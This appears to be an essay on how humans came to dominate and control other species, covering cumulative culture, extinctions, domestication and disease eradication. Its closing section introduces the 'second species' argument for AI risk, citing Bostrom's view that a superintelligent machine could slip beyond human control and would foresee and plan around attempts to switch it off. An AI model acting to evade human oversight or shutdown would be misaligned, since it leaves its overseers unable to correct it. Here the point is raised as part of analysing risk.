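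Mass kills did not always lead to extinction. Hunters on the North American plains drove bison over cliffs for thousands of years, and tens of millions of bison were still alive in 1800. In northern Syria, villagers about 5,500 years ago killed gazelles of all ages in large numbers, probably with kites (stone-walled traps), and the herds later disappeared from the area. Herding and farming were spreading there at the same time, so the kites may have been only part of the cause.

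Extinctions were heaviest on the landmasses that people could not reach without boats or warm clothing, so these technologies fit the pattern better than any weapon does. But this evidence rests on timing alone. The same journeys also brought fire, new diseases and a growing number of people, and the dates cannot show how much each contributed.

The spread of the bow is a partial test of what a better weapon does by itself. South of 55° north, the bow replaced the spear-thrower almost immediately. By then, bison, elk and moose had lived alongside human hunters for more than 10,000 years, and none died out when the hunters changed weapons.

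## Cumulative culture and what it owes to individual intelligence

Most of the people who took up the bow in western North America could learn to make and use one from someone who already knew how, instead of inventing it themselves. Researchers call this social learning, which means acquiring behaviour or knowledge by watching others or being taught by them. Many animals do it too, and a behaviour they learn this way is a tradition if it lasts for generations in a group. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from whales and birds, including songs, migration routes and ways of finding food.

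A tradition can last a long time without improving. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast were cracking nuts with stones more than 4,000 years ago, and chimpanzees there still do it in much the same way. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. A hunter's bow combines a shaped stave, a strong cord, straight shafts, feathers, glue and a point, and different people worked these out at different times. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls this accumulation a "ratchet effect", because each innovation builds on earlier ones. In practice, traditions are hard to distinguish from cumulative culture, because nobody can prove that a clever enough individual could not have invented something alone.

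### The explorers at Cooper Creek

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people survive mainly on inherited know-how and would be nearly helpless without it. One of his examples is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia from Melbourne in 1860. On the way back, Burke, Wills and John King became stranded at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases people can grind into flour.

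The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, ate large amounts of it, and grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that reduced the enzyme, including mixing the flour with plenty of water. The explorers had left out steps that seemed to make no difference. Burke and Wills died in 1861, probably in part from a lack of vitamin B1. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him until rescuers arrived.

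This is good evidence that intelligence is a poor short-term substitute for local knowledge. Reasoning would not have helped much, because the illness builds up over weeks and nothing about the flour makes the cause apparent. The Yandruwandha did not need to understand the chemistry either, as long as they followed the method. But the explorers were already exhausted and had only a few months. The case also cannot show how much intelligence earlier people needed to develop the method over many generations.

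### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If inherited knowledge is so important, humans may differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from one another. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and 105 children aged about two and a half. Children that young can already learn from others but have had little schooling.

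All three groups did the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward under moving cups, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find a reward and copying a solution they had been shown.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74% and both species of ape about half that. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have social skills that develop early and let them absorb the knowledge of their group, rather than simply having more of every kind of intelligence.

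The main objection is that the social tasks favoured the children. The experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children had also grown up in families that pointed at things and showed them what to do. The psychologist Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) gave similar tests to apes that people had raised in a rich social setting with a lot of communication. These apes did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially at communication, and their scores were close to those of Herrmann's children. Part of the social gap may therefore come from upbringing.

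The equal scores on physical tasks also don't last. Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two, the children and apes were about equal on physical problems, but by four the children were ahead. The children might have a general advantage that appears later, or two more years of learning from adults might have put them ahead. Herrmann's result is good evidence that the social difference appears first, but it cannot show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about objects.

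### A puzzle box with three stages

Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested accumulation more directly with a three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button then let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Each stage depended on the one before, so group members could build up the full solution by copying and extending one another's discoveries.

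After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four more had reached the middle one. No capuchin monkey reached the last stage in 53 hours. Children aged three and four had only two and a half hours, yet in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage. The chimpanzees and capuchins mostly worked alone, while the children explained the box to one another, copied one another's actions and shared their rewards. Children who received more of this help got further.

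The children may have had an advantage because they had seen buttons and dials before. The apes may also have had less reason to continue, since chimpanzees that already have a way to get food often stick with it. The team tried to rule this out by making the later rewards much more attractive. The experiment lasted hours, whereas cumulative culture takes generations, so it tested the abilities needed for accumulation more than accumulation itself.

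Later experiments make the difference between humans and other animals look smaller. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that none of them opened in three months. After the team trained a few to open it, 14 others learned the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees could learn from a trained bee how to do a two-step task that untrained bees failed to solve alone. Some animals can evidently learn from others what they don't discover for themselves. But in both experiments, people taught the first animals the solution, and neither species has produced anything like the long series of improvements behind a bow.

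### How the number of learners affects skill

Even good copiers make mistakes, so a skill can decay over generations. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) models mathematically when improvement outpaces this loss. The model represents each person's skill at a task, such as making nets, as a number. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

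The result depends on three quantities:

- **a** is the copying loss, or how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied.
- **b** is the spread of learners' results.
- **N** is the number of learners.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the most common skill level in a generation is m, the average is m + 0.577b. The most skilled of N people will, on average, have a skill of

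m + b(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The next generation copies this person and loses a, so its most common level is m + b(0.577 + ln N) − a. The spread does not change, so the average rises or falls by the same amount as the most common level. To find the change in average skill, written Δz, subtract the old level, m, from the new one:

Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The copying loss always lowers skill, while the other term always raises it because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally good for the next generation to copy. A wider spread also helps because it produces more lucky improvements, though also more failures. Because N enters as a logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same amount, about 0.69b.

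Skill holds steady (Δz is zero) when N equals e^(a/b − 0.577). A skill with a/b = 7 needs about 620 learners, and a harder one with a/b = 9 needs about 4,550. With fewer learners, the skill decays even though everyone copies the best person available.

The table shows the change per generation for these two skills before and after a population falls from 5,000 learners to 800, with b set to 1.

| Skill | 5,000 learners | 800 learners |
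|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy (a = 7) | +2.09 | +0.26 |
| Harder to copy (a = 9) | +0.09 | −1.74 |

The same fall in population slows progress in the easier skill and reverses it in the harder one. People are no less intelligent than before, because a and b stay the same. Even if people sometimes rediscover the harder skill, it fades again while the population is small.

### Tasmania after the seas rose

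Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower, and rising water cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives an N of about 800.

The Tasmanians then had a toolkit of about 24 items, according to Henrich. People on the mainland had almost all of these, as well as hundreds of more specialised tools, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, many kinds of net and sewn bark canoes. One Tasmanian site had one bone tool for every 3 stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period. That fits the model's prediction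 that simple skills can improve while harder ones decline.

Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the effort in their cool, wet climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder and has similar food. The people there made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools, and had barbed spears, sewn clothing and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a strong reply to the idea that such tools are useless on a cold coast, but it covers only two places, which also differ in other ways.

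Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of the supposed decline. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making things that were harder to produce, such as woven baskets and waterproof shelters. If the model is right, they should have lost the harder skills first.

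Henrich suggests that the bone tools were used to make fitted winter clothing. If so, sewing may have been the difficult skill that people lost, but none of the clothing has survived. The evidence for fishing is also doubtful. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has argued that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Vaesen's team call Tasmanian boats seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull while swimming.

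Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolated people lose difficult skills, but better evidence that they miss out on other people's inventions. After the sea rose, the Tasmanians could not learn about the spear-thrower from the mainland, whether they had lost it or never had it.

### Pacific islands and other tests

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools that ten Pacific island groups used around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has 16 (Ridley, *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*).

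Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts. The average tool in Hawaii, which had 275,000 people, was about twice as complex as the average tool in Malekula, which had 1,100. Contact with other islands seemed to matter too. Yap, which had many trading partners, had 43 kinds of tools, while remote Santa Cruz had 24, though its population was almost as large.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the direction of causation is uncertain because better fishing tools can also feed more people. Vaesen's team add that large societies tend to have specialists. A full-time canoe builder has more time to practise, which could produce complex tools without any of the effects in Henrich's model. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* also examines the Pacific data and concludes that they do not support the model.

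Vaesen's team found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two supported population size, and both were of people who produced their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result for 40 groups of farmers and herders. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food has usually been a better predictor. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American groups that had more elaborate toolkits where that risk was higher, presumably because specialised tools made a failed hunt less likely.

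Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that these studies counted the wrong population. The model's N is the number of people who share information, and hunter-gatherers on a continent share it with their neighbours. A band of 500 with many visitors may have thousands of potential teachers. The objection is fair and explains why an effect might show up on islands and not on continents. It also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can rarely measure who learned from whom in the past. The people who spread across Australia and the Americas were hunter-gatherers, so the evidence is weakest for the groups that matter most for explaining the extinctions.

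Vaesen's team also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They argue that children in most small societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, they found no link between population size and skill when learners copied only a parent or only the most common behaviour. Henrich and colleagues reply that learners typically start with their parents and later copy someone better. Young Aka hunters in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

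The model still works if some learners copy a parent and others copy the best person. Suppose the split is even and both groups lose some skill when they copy. The half that copies the best person can maintain the easier skill if it has about 620 members, so the whole population needs at most about 1,240. Learning from parents is a serious problem for the model only if hardly anyone looks for a better teacher.

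Experiments on group size have given mixed results. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they designed arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper planes flew further over successive generations when each participant had one earlier plane-maker to learn from, and did not improve when each had two or four. Having more designs to study may have overloaded people's memory. More teachers help only if learners can tell which one to copy and have the attention to do it.

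### When accumulation began

Stone tools give the longest record of cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make tools from different periods. To estimate what toolmakers can do without inherited technique, they looked at tools made by other primates, stone flaked by inexperienced people and flakes struck at random.

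Until about 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking took one to six steps, within the range of these comparisons. Between then and 600,000 years ago, it took four to seven. After that, it took five to 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

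Earlier people may have accumulated knowledge that left no trace in stone, such as how to find water or prepare plants, so cumulative culture could have begun earlier. The number of steps in making a tool is also only a rough guide to how hard it is to invent. But experiments with living people support the later part of the record. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* reports that many of the more advanced stone tools of this period would be difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching.

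*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in Africa's oldest well-documented stone tool tradition long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make the tools. They apparently kept the tradition going for about a million years while adding little complexity, so faithful copying was not enough for improvements to accumulate.

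Mammal extinctions did not accelerate until more than 500,000 years after Paige and Perreault's date for the start of cumulative culture. This delay suggests that the capacity for cumulative culture, like a large brain, was not enough on its own to produce human dominance. Extinctions may have accelerated later because people had accumulated more knowledge, grown more numerous and become able to reach new places.

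### Whether culture replaces intelligence as the explanation

Some researchers conclude that culture, rather than intelligence, explains human power. They argue that individual humans are not especially good at solving new problems and succeed by drawing on a store of solutions that nobody fully understands. Derex and colleagues (2019) found support for this in an experiment with a wheel that rolled down a track. Each participant tried to make the wheel faster by moving weights along its spokes, and could see the previous participant's last settings. The wheel became faster from one participant to the next, but participants did not get better at explaining why.

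Henrich also points to tasks in which chimpanzees do well. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, beat university students at remembering the positions of numerals that flashed on a screen for about a fifth of a second. People who practised the task later did about as well as Ayumu, so his result is not good evidence of a better memory. Still, humans do not obviously outperform chimpanzees in every mental ability.

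Others reply that the capacity for culture is itself the cognitive advantage. The best evidence comes from apes raised by humans, which shows that exposure to human culture is not enough to produce human abilities. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, Donald, and treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua did better than Donald on several early tests. After nine months she had not learned to say any words, while Donald had begun to imitate her food calls. Apes raised by humans can learn a good deal, but none has acquired the skills of an ordinary adult human.

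Steven Pinker argues in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that people also reason about cause and effect during their own lives, for example when they work out from tracks where an animal has gone. Reasoning can guide the search for improvements, so people need not wait for lucky mistakes. In the wheel experiment, too, participants had to recognise which settings had worked and decide what to try next.

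This disagreement depends partly on whether one compares groups within a species or compares different species. Henrich's model treats mental ability as constant within a species, so differences in skill depend on N, the number of learners. Differences in ability between species change a and b. Suppose chimpanzees lost twice as much as humans did when they copied a certain skill, which raised a/b from 7 to 14. The number of learners needed for the skill to accumulate improvements would rise from about 620 to about 675,000, which is more than all the wild chimpanzees alive today. A modest difference in learning could therefore determine whether a species accumulates any culture at all. Once it does, that culture could grow enormously with no further change in the brain.

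The answer also depends on what counts as intelligence. If it means only solving unfamiliar problems alone, the evidence is strong that culture is the main source of human power. But intelligence also includes an individual's ability to learn from others, and by that definition some gap between humans and other apes was almost certainly necessary for cumulative culture. The size of the gap does not necessarily determine the amount of power, since people with much the same brains have had technology ranging from stone-tipped spears to ocean-going ships.

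The ability to learn may also be partly cultural. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that skills such as imitation are "cognitive gadgets", which children acquire from the people around them much as they learn to read. Sperber objects in *Instinct or gadget* that Heyes treats skills as either evolved or culturally acquired, when a skill could be both. If Heyes is even partly right, a test of an adult's ability to learn also measures some effects of culture.

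### Brains and culture evolving together

Over longer periods, culture also changed the body and brain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes how. If some members of a group use sharp stones to cut meat, those with stronger grips do it better, so they eat better and leave more children. As strong grips become more common, the group relies more on stone tools, which makes a strong grip and improvements to the tools more useful.

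The same process could have enlarged the brain. An adult human's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Cutting and cooking food makes more of its energy available with less chewing. Groups with better techniques could therefore have supported larger brains, and larger brains could have helped their children learn those techniques and add to them. Once people depended on complicated skills, children who learned slowly would have been at a greater disadvantage.

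Fossils and tools rarely show whether a change in the body or a change in toolmaking came first. Key gives the example of a small projection on a bone in the palm that steadies the hand under heavy loads. The oldest known projection is 1.42 million years old, whereas large stone handaxes appeared about 1.8 million years ago. Using handaxes may have favoured people with the projection, or the projection may have come first and made handaxes practical. Few hand bones survive from the period, so a slightly older find could change which appears to have come first. The order is even harder to establish for brains, because a skull preserves a brain's size and outer shape but not what it could do.

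A better fossil record would help establish the order of events, but it could not show what percentage of the credit belongs to better learning and what percentage to larger populations. In Henrich's model, 800 learners cannot sustain the harder skill when a/b = 9. They could if better learning cut a/b to 7, or if their number grew to 5,000 with no change in learning. Neither change accounts for a fixed share of the result, because the effect of each depends on the level of the other. The two changes are not even separate when a larger population favours better learners and better learners can feed a larger population.

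The roles of culture and individual intelligence are easier to separate in periods when only one of them changed much. Human brains have not grown over the past 100,000 years, while techniques and populations have grown enormously, so culture is the better explanation for most of the increase in human power since then. Some archaeologists think a late change in the brain, like the one Klein proposed, happened early enough to explain new kinds of artefact in Africa 90,000 to 70,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that these artefacts disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and returned later, which would be strange if they depended on a lasting improvement in the brain. A change in population could explain both the loss and the return, though Vaesen's team cite South African studies that looked for such a link and did not find one.

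## From causing extinctions to exercising control

Techniques that built up over generations made people better at killing animals and, in the last 12,000 years, also at keeping them alive. Ice Age hunters could do little to keep animals alive, so they dominated the mammoth but had hardly any control over it.

### Domestication and the end of the aurochs

A hunter usually gains most from killing a large adult, but a herder does better to kill young males and keep the females for breeding and milk, because a few males can father all the next year's young. Goat bones from early villages in the Zagros Mountains of Iran fit the herders' pattern, according to *Inferring Domestic Goat Demographic History Through Ancient Genome Imputation*, which puts the start of goat management before about 8200 BCE. DNA from the same bones has signs of recent inbreeding, which we would expect if people limited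 which goats could mate. At Aşıklı in central Turkey, archaeologists found dung, urine salts and the bones of many newborn lambs inside the settlement. *The Population History of Domestic Sheep Revealed by Paleogenomes* dates this early sheep-keeping to between 8300 and 8100 BCE.

The change from hunting to herding was probably gradual, and the first herders may not have planned to create a domestic animal. But someone who spares the females so that there will be more goats next year is controlling the herd in the strict sense, because they are steering what happens to it.

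Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox that once lived across much of Eurasia and North Africa. *The Genomic Landscape of Cattle* (Liu, Dao and colleagues, 2026) traces taurine (humpless) cattle to a small number of aurochs that people captured in the Near East about 10,500 years ago. People in the Indus Valley domesticated the humped zebu separately, more than 8,000 years ago. Farmers had brought cattle into Europe by about 8,500 years ago, and Columbus shipped some to the Caribbean in 1493. There are now more than a thousand breeds.

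The wild aurochs died out in the meantime. By the sixteenth century the last herd lived in one Polish forest, where the king reserved the hunting for himself and employed gamekeepers to look after the animals. A royal survey in 1564 counted 38. The last one died in 1627. The crown wanted to save the aurochs and had records of its decline, but could not keep out cattle disease or stop villagers' herds from eating the grass, and had no second herd elsewhere. The wild forms of dogs, pigs and goats still exist, as *The genomic legacy of aurochs hybridisation in ancient and modern Iberian cattle* points out, so domestication does not have to end with the wild form's extinction.

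### States, firearms and industry

Farmers controlled their livestock, but most of farming's effect on wildlife came from people who wanted land and gave little thought to what had lived there. Removing or protecting a wild species across a whole country requires many people to follow the same policy for a long time, and states made that easier. English kings paid hunters to kill wolves and granted land to people who promised to do so. Wolves had disappeared from England by about 1500, before hunters there had useful guns. Eliminating them was easier because the sea prevented wolves from returning from France.

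Firearms and railways made killing much faster without necessarily giving anyone more control. Bison herds had survived thousands of years of cliff drives, but they collapsed after commercial hunters with long-range rifles began sending hides by rail to distant tanneries in the 1870s. By 1889 only about a thousand bison were left of tens of millions. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter because it deprived Plains peoples of food. The hunters were destroying their own trade. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect the bison, but President Grant let it lapse unsigned.

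Industrial whalers with engines and explosive harpoons could catch the fastest and largest whales, and they killed so many in the mid-twentieth century that the industry ran short of whales. The main whaling countries had agreed in 1946 to set catch limits together, but for years they set them too high.

### The weight of the world's mammals

Counts of extinct species leave out most of this change. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates the total weight, or biomass, of all living mammals over time. The table combines these estimates with more detailed figures from the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

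| Group | 1850 (million tonnes) | Today (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | About 70 | About 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | About 130 | About 40 |
| People and domesticated mammals | About 200 | About 1,100 |

Wild mammals made up half the weight of all mammals in 1850 and make up about 5% now. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all 5,000 or so species of wild land mammal do today. Marine mammals lost about 70% of their biomass, although only about 2% of their species died out.

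The team warn that the historical figures rest on limited data, and estimates for earlier periods are weaker still. Our World in Data puts the biomass of wild land mammals at 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million by 10,000 years ago. If those figures are roughly right, wild land mammals lost about a quarter of their biomass during the period of the great extinctions, and most of the total loss came after farming began. But *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* cautions that many people who quote prehistoric totals ignore how uncertain they are.

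The growth in livestock is good evidence of control, because farmers decide how many cattle to breed and when to slaughter them. The decline in wild land mammals is mostly evidence of dominance, because nobody set a target of 20 million tonnes for their total mass and no government could have enforced one.

### How people eradicated smallpox

The best evidence of deliberate control over another species comes from two viruses that people set out to eliminate, smallpox and rinderpest. Viruses have no intelligence, yet smallpox killed people for well over a thousand years before anyone could stop it. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but smallpox was still spreading in 31 countries in 1967.

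Eradicating smallpox first required an agreement between states that had been missing, according to an interview with Donald Henderson, who led the international campaign (Henderson and Klepac 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign in 1958, but for years hardly anyone funded it. Four earlier attempts to eradicate a disease had failed, including one against malaria that cost more than $2.5 billion. In 1966, after three days of debate, the World Health Assembly narrowly approved $2.4 million a year for smallpox, with 60 votes when 58 were needed.

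The vaccine also had to withstand tropical heat. A freeze-dried version could last more than a month at 37°C, but few laboratories made it, and in 1967 perhaps 80% of the vaccine intended for the campaign was seriously substandard. Henderson's staff arranged independent testing and wrote a production manual, and by 1973 every batch met the standard. A new forked needle used a quarter of the normal dose, and people could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

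Henderson considered good vaccine even more important than tracking cases, and Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had a system for tracking it. Elsewhere, vaccination alone was not enough. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* gives the example of Central Java, where more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated by 1969. That still left up to about 1.15 million people unvaccinated, and nearly all of that year's cases, about 1,700, were among them.

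The campaign therefore needed to know where the virus was. Health centres sent in weekly reports, and teams went to each outbreak to vaccinate everyone nearby. In India the reports passed through so many offices that they arrived too late, so 130,000 health workers searched village by village and eventually house by house. Their first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India's last case came just over 18 months after the searches began. In Indonesia, one worker could map outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asking who had it.

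The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* explains that eradication was possible because the virus infected only humans, did not persist unnoticed in the body and caused easily recognised symptoms, and because a single vaccination gave long-lasting protection.

### How people eradicated rinderpest

Rinderpest, a virus of cattle and related animals, could kill 95% or more of those it infected. Roeder and Rich write in *The Global Effort to Eradicate Rinderpest* (2009) that it is probably about as old as cattle-keeping and is the likely ancestor of human measles. If so, people who gained control over cattle also exposed themselves to a disease they could not control for thousands of years.

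European states eliminated rinderpest by 1928, mainly through laws that required farmers to isolate and slaughter infected animals and restricted the movement of others. Africa's first multi-country campaign cleared the disease from most of the west and centre of the continent but missed herds that migrated between Mali and Mauritania. Governments did not keep up vaccination, immunity faded, and the virus spread again from herds where it had survived. A new continental programme began in 1986.

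Vaccinating every herd against rinderpest was too expensive for some countries and did not work well where herders moved around. According to *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination*, several lagging countries succeeded within a few years of concentrating on infected communities, which they could find only with good surveillance and local help. The last confirmed case was in Kenya in 2001, and international bodies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

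The fight against rinderpest also created many of the institutions that eradicated it. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Ten years on, Rinderpest eradication highlights the value of vaccines* lists the world's first veterinary school, opened in Lyon in 1761, and the organisation itself, founded in 1924. The organisation still keeps vaccine in reserve in case the virus escapes from a laboratory that holds it.

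### Rats, rabbits and malaria

People have tried just as hard to control some other species and failed. Cities and property owners have fought rats for centuries and now spend about $500 million a year worldwide on controlling them. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) used public complaints and inspections to estimate trends in 16 cities over 7 to 17 years. Rat numbers rose in 11 cities and fell in three, and richer cities did no better than poorer ones. Complaints are an imperfect measure, but they match trapping results fairly well.

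City rats live largely on food that people throw away, and most control programmes rely on poison and traps instead of securing the rubbish. People can eliminate rats where none can return. Helicopters dropped poisoned bait across the sub-Antarctic island of South Georgia, and conservationists declared it free of rats in 2018. In New York, the same result would require millions of residents to permanently change how they store their waste.

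Australia's rabbits are a better test of whether a determined state can control a wild mammal, because the government has been trying for more than 70 years. A landowner released rabbits for hunting in 1859, and by 1950 there were 600 million, according to *Biological control of rabbits*, a summary by CSIRO, the national science agency. That year CSIRO released the myxoma virus. It killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, according to Scimex's *Primary producers and threatened species get big lift from rabbit biocontrol*, and cut the population by more than 90%.

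Within two years, milder strains of the virus had appeared and rabbits were evolving resistance. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) compiles 45 years of tests in which researchers infected wild-caught rabbits. By 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of rabbits from one district in Victoria. Resistance then levelled off, but rose again after the government introduced fleas to spread the virus more effectively.

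The government released a second virus in 1996, which kept numbers low for more than a decade before rabbits began to develop resistance to it too. A related strain, first found in Australia in 2015, then reduced the population by about 60%. According to a campaign group cited in AAP's *Rabbit plague looms amid calls for new biocontrols*, there were again more than 200 million rabbits. In the Australian Government's *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol*, ministers announced a A$4 million project to look for new strains, because the existing ones lose their effect as virus and rabbit evolve together. Australia still has far fewer rabbits than in 1950, so it has some control over them, but it has to keep paying to maintain that control.

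People have controlled malaria in some countries but not worldwide. UN News (2025) reports that 47 countries, including Egypt, and one territory are officially free of the disease, and that control efforts have prevented 14 million deaths since 2000. Yet malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, when funding was only 42% of the target. The parasite and the mosquitoes that carry it both evolve. In 48 of the 53 countries that reported results, mosquitoes resist the main insecticide on bed nets, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026), and partial resistance to the main drug is spreading among parasites in eastern Africa. Some parasites have also lost the gene whose product rapid tests detect, so an infected person can test negative.

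### Which traits help a species to resist

Fast breeding helps a species most. If people kill 90% of a rabbit population and the survivors triple in number each year, the population recovers in about two years. The slow-breeding species in the earlier overkill example, with a maximum growth rate of 5% a year, would need at least 46 years, and people could easily return to kill more before then.

Small animals also tend to be numerous, so it is more likely that some can survive a new threat. If all 600 million rabbits had caught a virus that kills 99.8%, 1.2 million would have lived to breed. If 10,000 elephants caught an equally deadly virus, 20 would survive, perhaps too scattered to find one another. Elephants can evolve under pressure from people, but the deaths do much more harm to their population. During Mozambique's civil war, poachers killed about 90% of the elephants in Gorongosa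 National Park for ivory and meat. The share of females born without tusks rose from under a fifth to about half, because poachers had less reason to shoot them.

Species that can hide are also harder to control, and size affects how well they hide. A rat can live inside a wall, but hunters can see an elephant from far away, and one carcass is worth days of tracking. Diseases also differ in how easy they are to detect. Smallpox caused a rash that a child could identify, while many people carry malaria parasites without feeling ill.

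Their usefulness to people has made cattle and sheep enormously numerous, but they do not resist people, who decide when most of them breed and die. Usefulness protects a species only if people can breed the animals faster than they use them up. It did not protect whales, which were extremely useful but which nobody could farm. Even Asian elephants, which people have trained for thousands of years, reproduce so slowly that their keepers have mostly caught new ones from the wild.

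None of these traits requires much intelligence. Elephants and whales have the largest brains of any animals and are among the most intelligent, yet they have done far worse against people than rabbits and mosquitoes have. Intelligence helps somewhat, since rats learn to avoid bait that has made them ill, but it did not make up for slow breeding in the largest animals.

### Restraint and recovery

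Large animals can recover when people choose to let them. About 1,200 Eurasian beavers were left in 1900, after centuries of hunting for fur and for castoreum, a scented secretion used in medicine and perfume. Governments banned or limited hunting, conservationists returned beavers to rivers where they had disappeared, and there are now more than a million.

Great whales have recovered much less. A ban on commercial hunting took effect in 1986, but marine mammal biomass is still only about 30% of its 1850 level. People can stop a decline, but how fast the animals then increase depends mostly on how fast they breed. Ron Milo, one of Greenspoon's co-authors, concludes that it is best not to hunt vulnerable populations in the first place.

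The European bison came even closer to extinction than the beaver. Hunters shot the last wild one in 1927, leaving about 50 in zoos and private parks. Owners in several countries had already formed a society to save the species. They exchanged animals, recorded the parents of every calf in a pedigree book to limit inbreeding, and in 1952 began releasing bison into the Białowieża Forest in Poland. The 16,000% growth since the early 1960s started from those captive animals.

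Three centuries earlier, Polish gamekeepers had tried and failed to save the aurochs. They were no less intelligent than the people who saved the bison, but they had one herd in one forest, no knowledge of genetics and nobody abroad to exchange animals with. Other kinds of control also came late. People with modern-sized brains lived for nearly 290,000 years before anyone herded goats, and it took another 10,000 years to eradicate a disease. Over that time, people gained vaccines, written records and organisations that could keep thousands of strangers working on the same problem for decades.

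## The argument that greater intelligence brings control, premise by premise

The people who lost the aurochs had much the same brains as those who saved the bison. The second species argument concerns the much larger gap in intelligence between humans and other animals. Its supporters expect AI to surpass human intelligence by a similar margin, but they disagree about how much of human power comes from intelligence.

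### The main versions

Bostrom attributes human dominance to capabilities that the brains of other animals lack. He thinks a machine with greater general intelligence than humans could become extremely powerful, "possibly beyond our control". In his account, brains brought about human dominance partly through indirect effects. The first chapter of *Superintelligence* describes how people's ability to think abstractly, communicate and accumulate knowledge gave them better technology, and how farming then brought denser populations, more ideas and specialised skills. In a 2015 talk, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, he asked why chimpanzees had not switched humanity off, and answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them.

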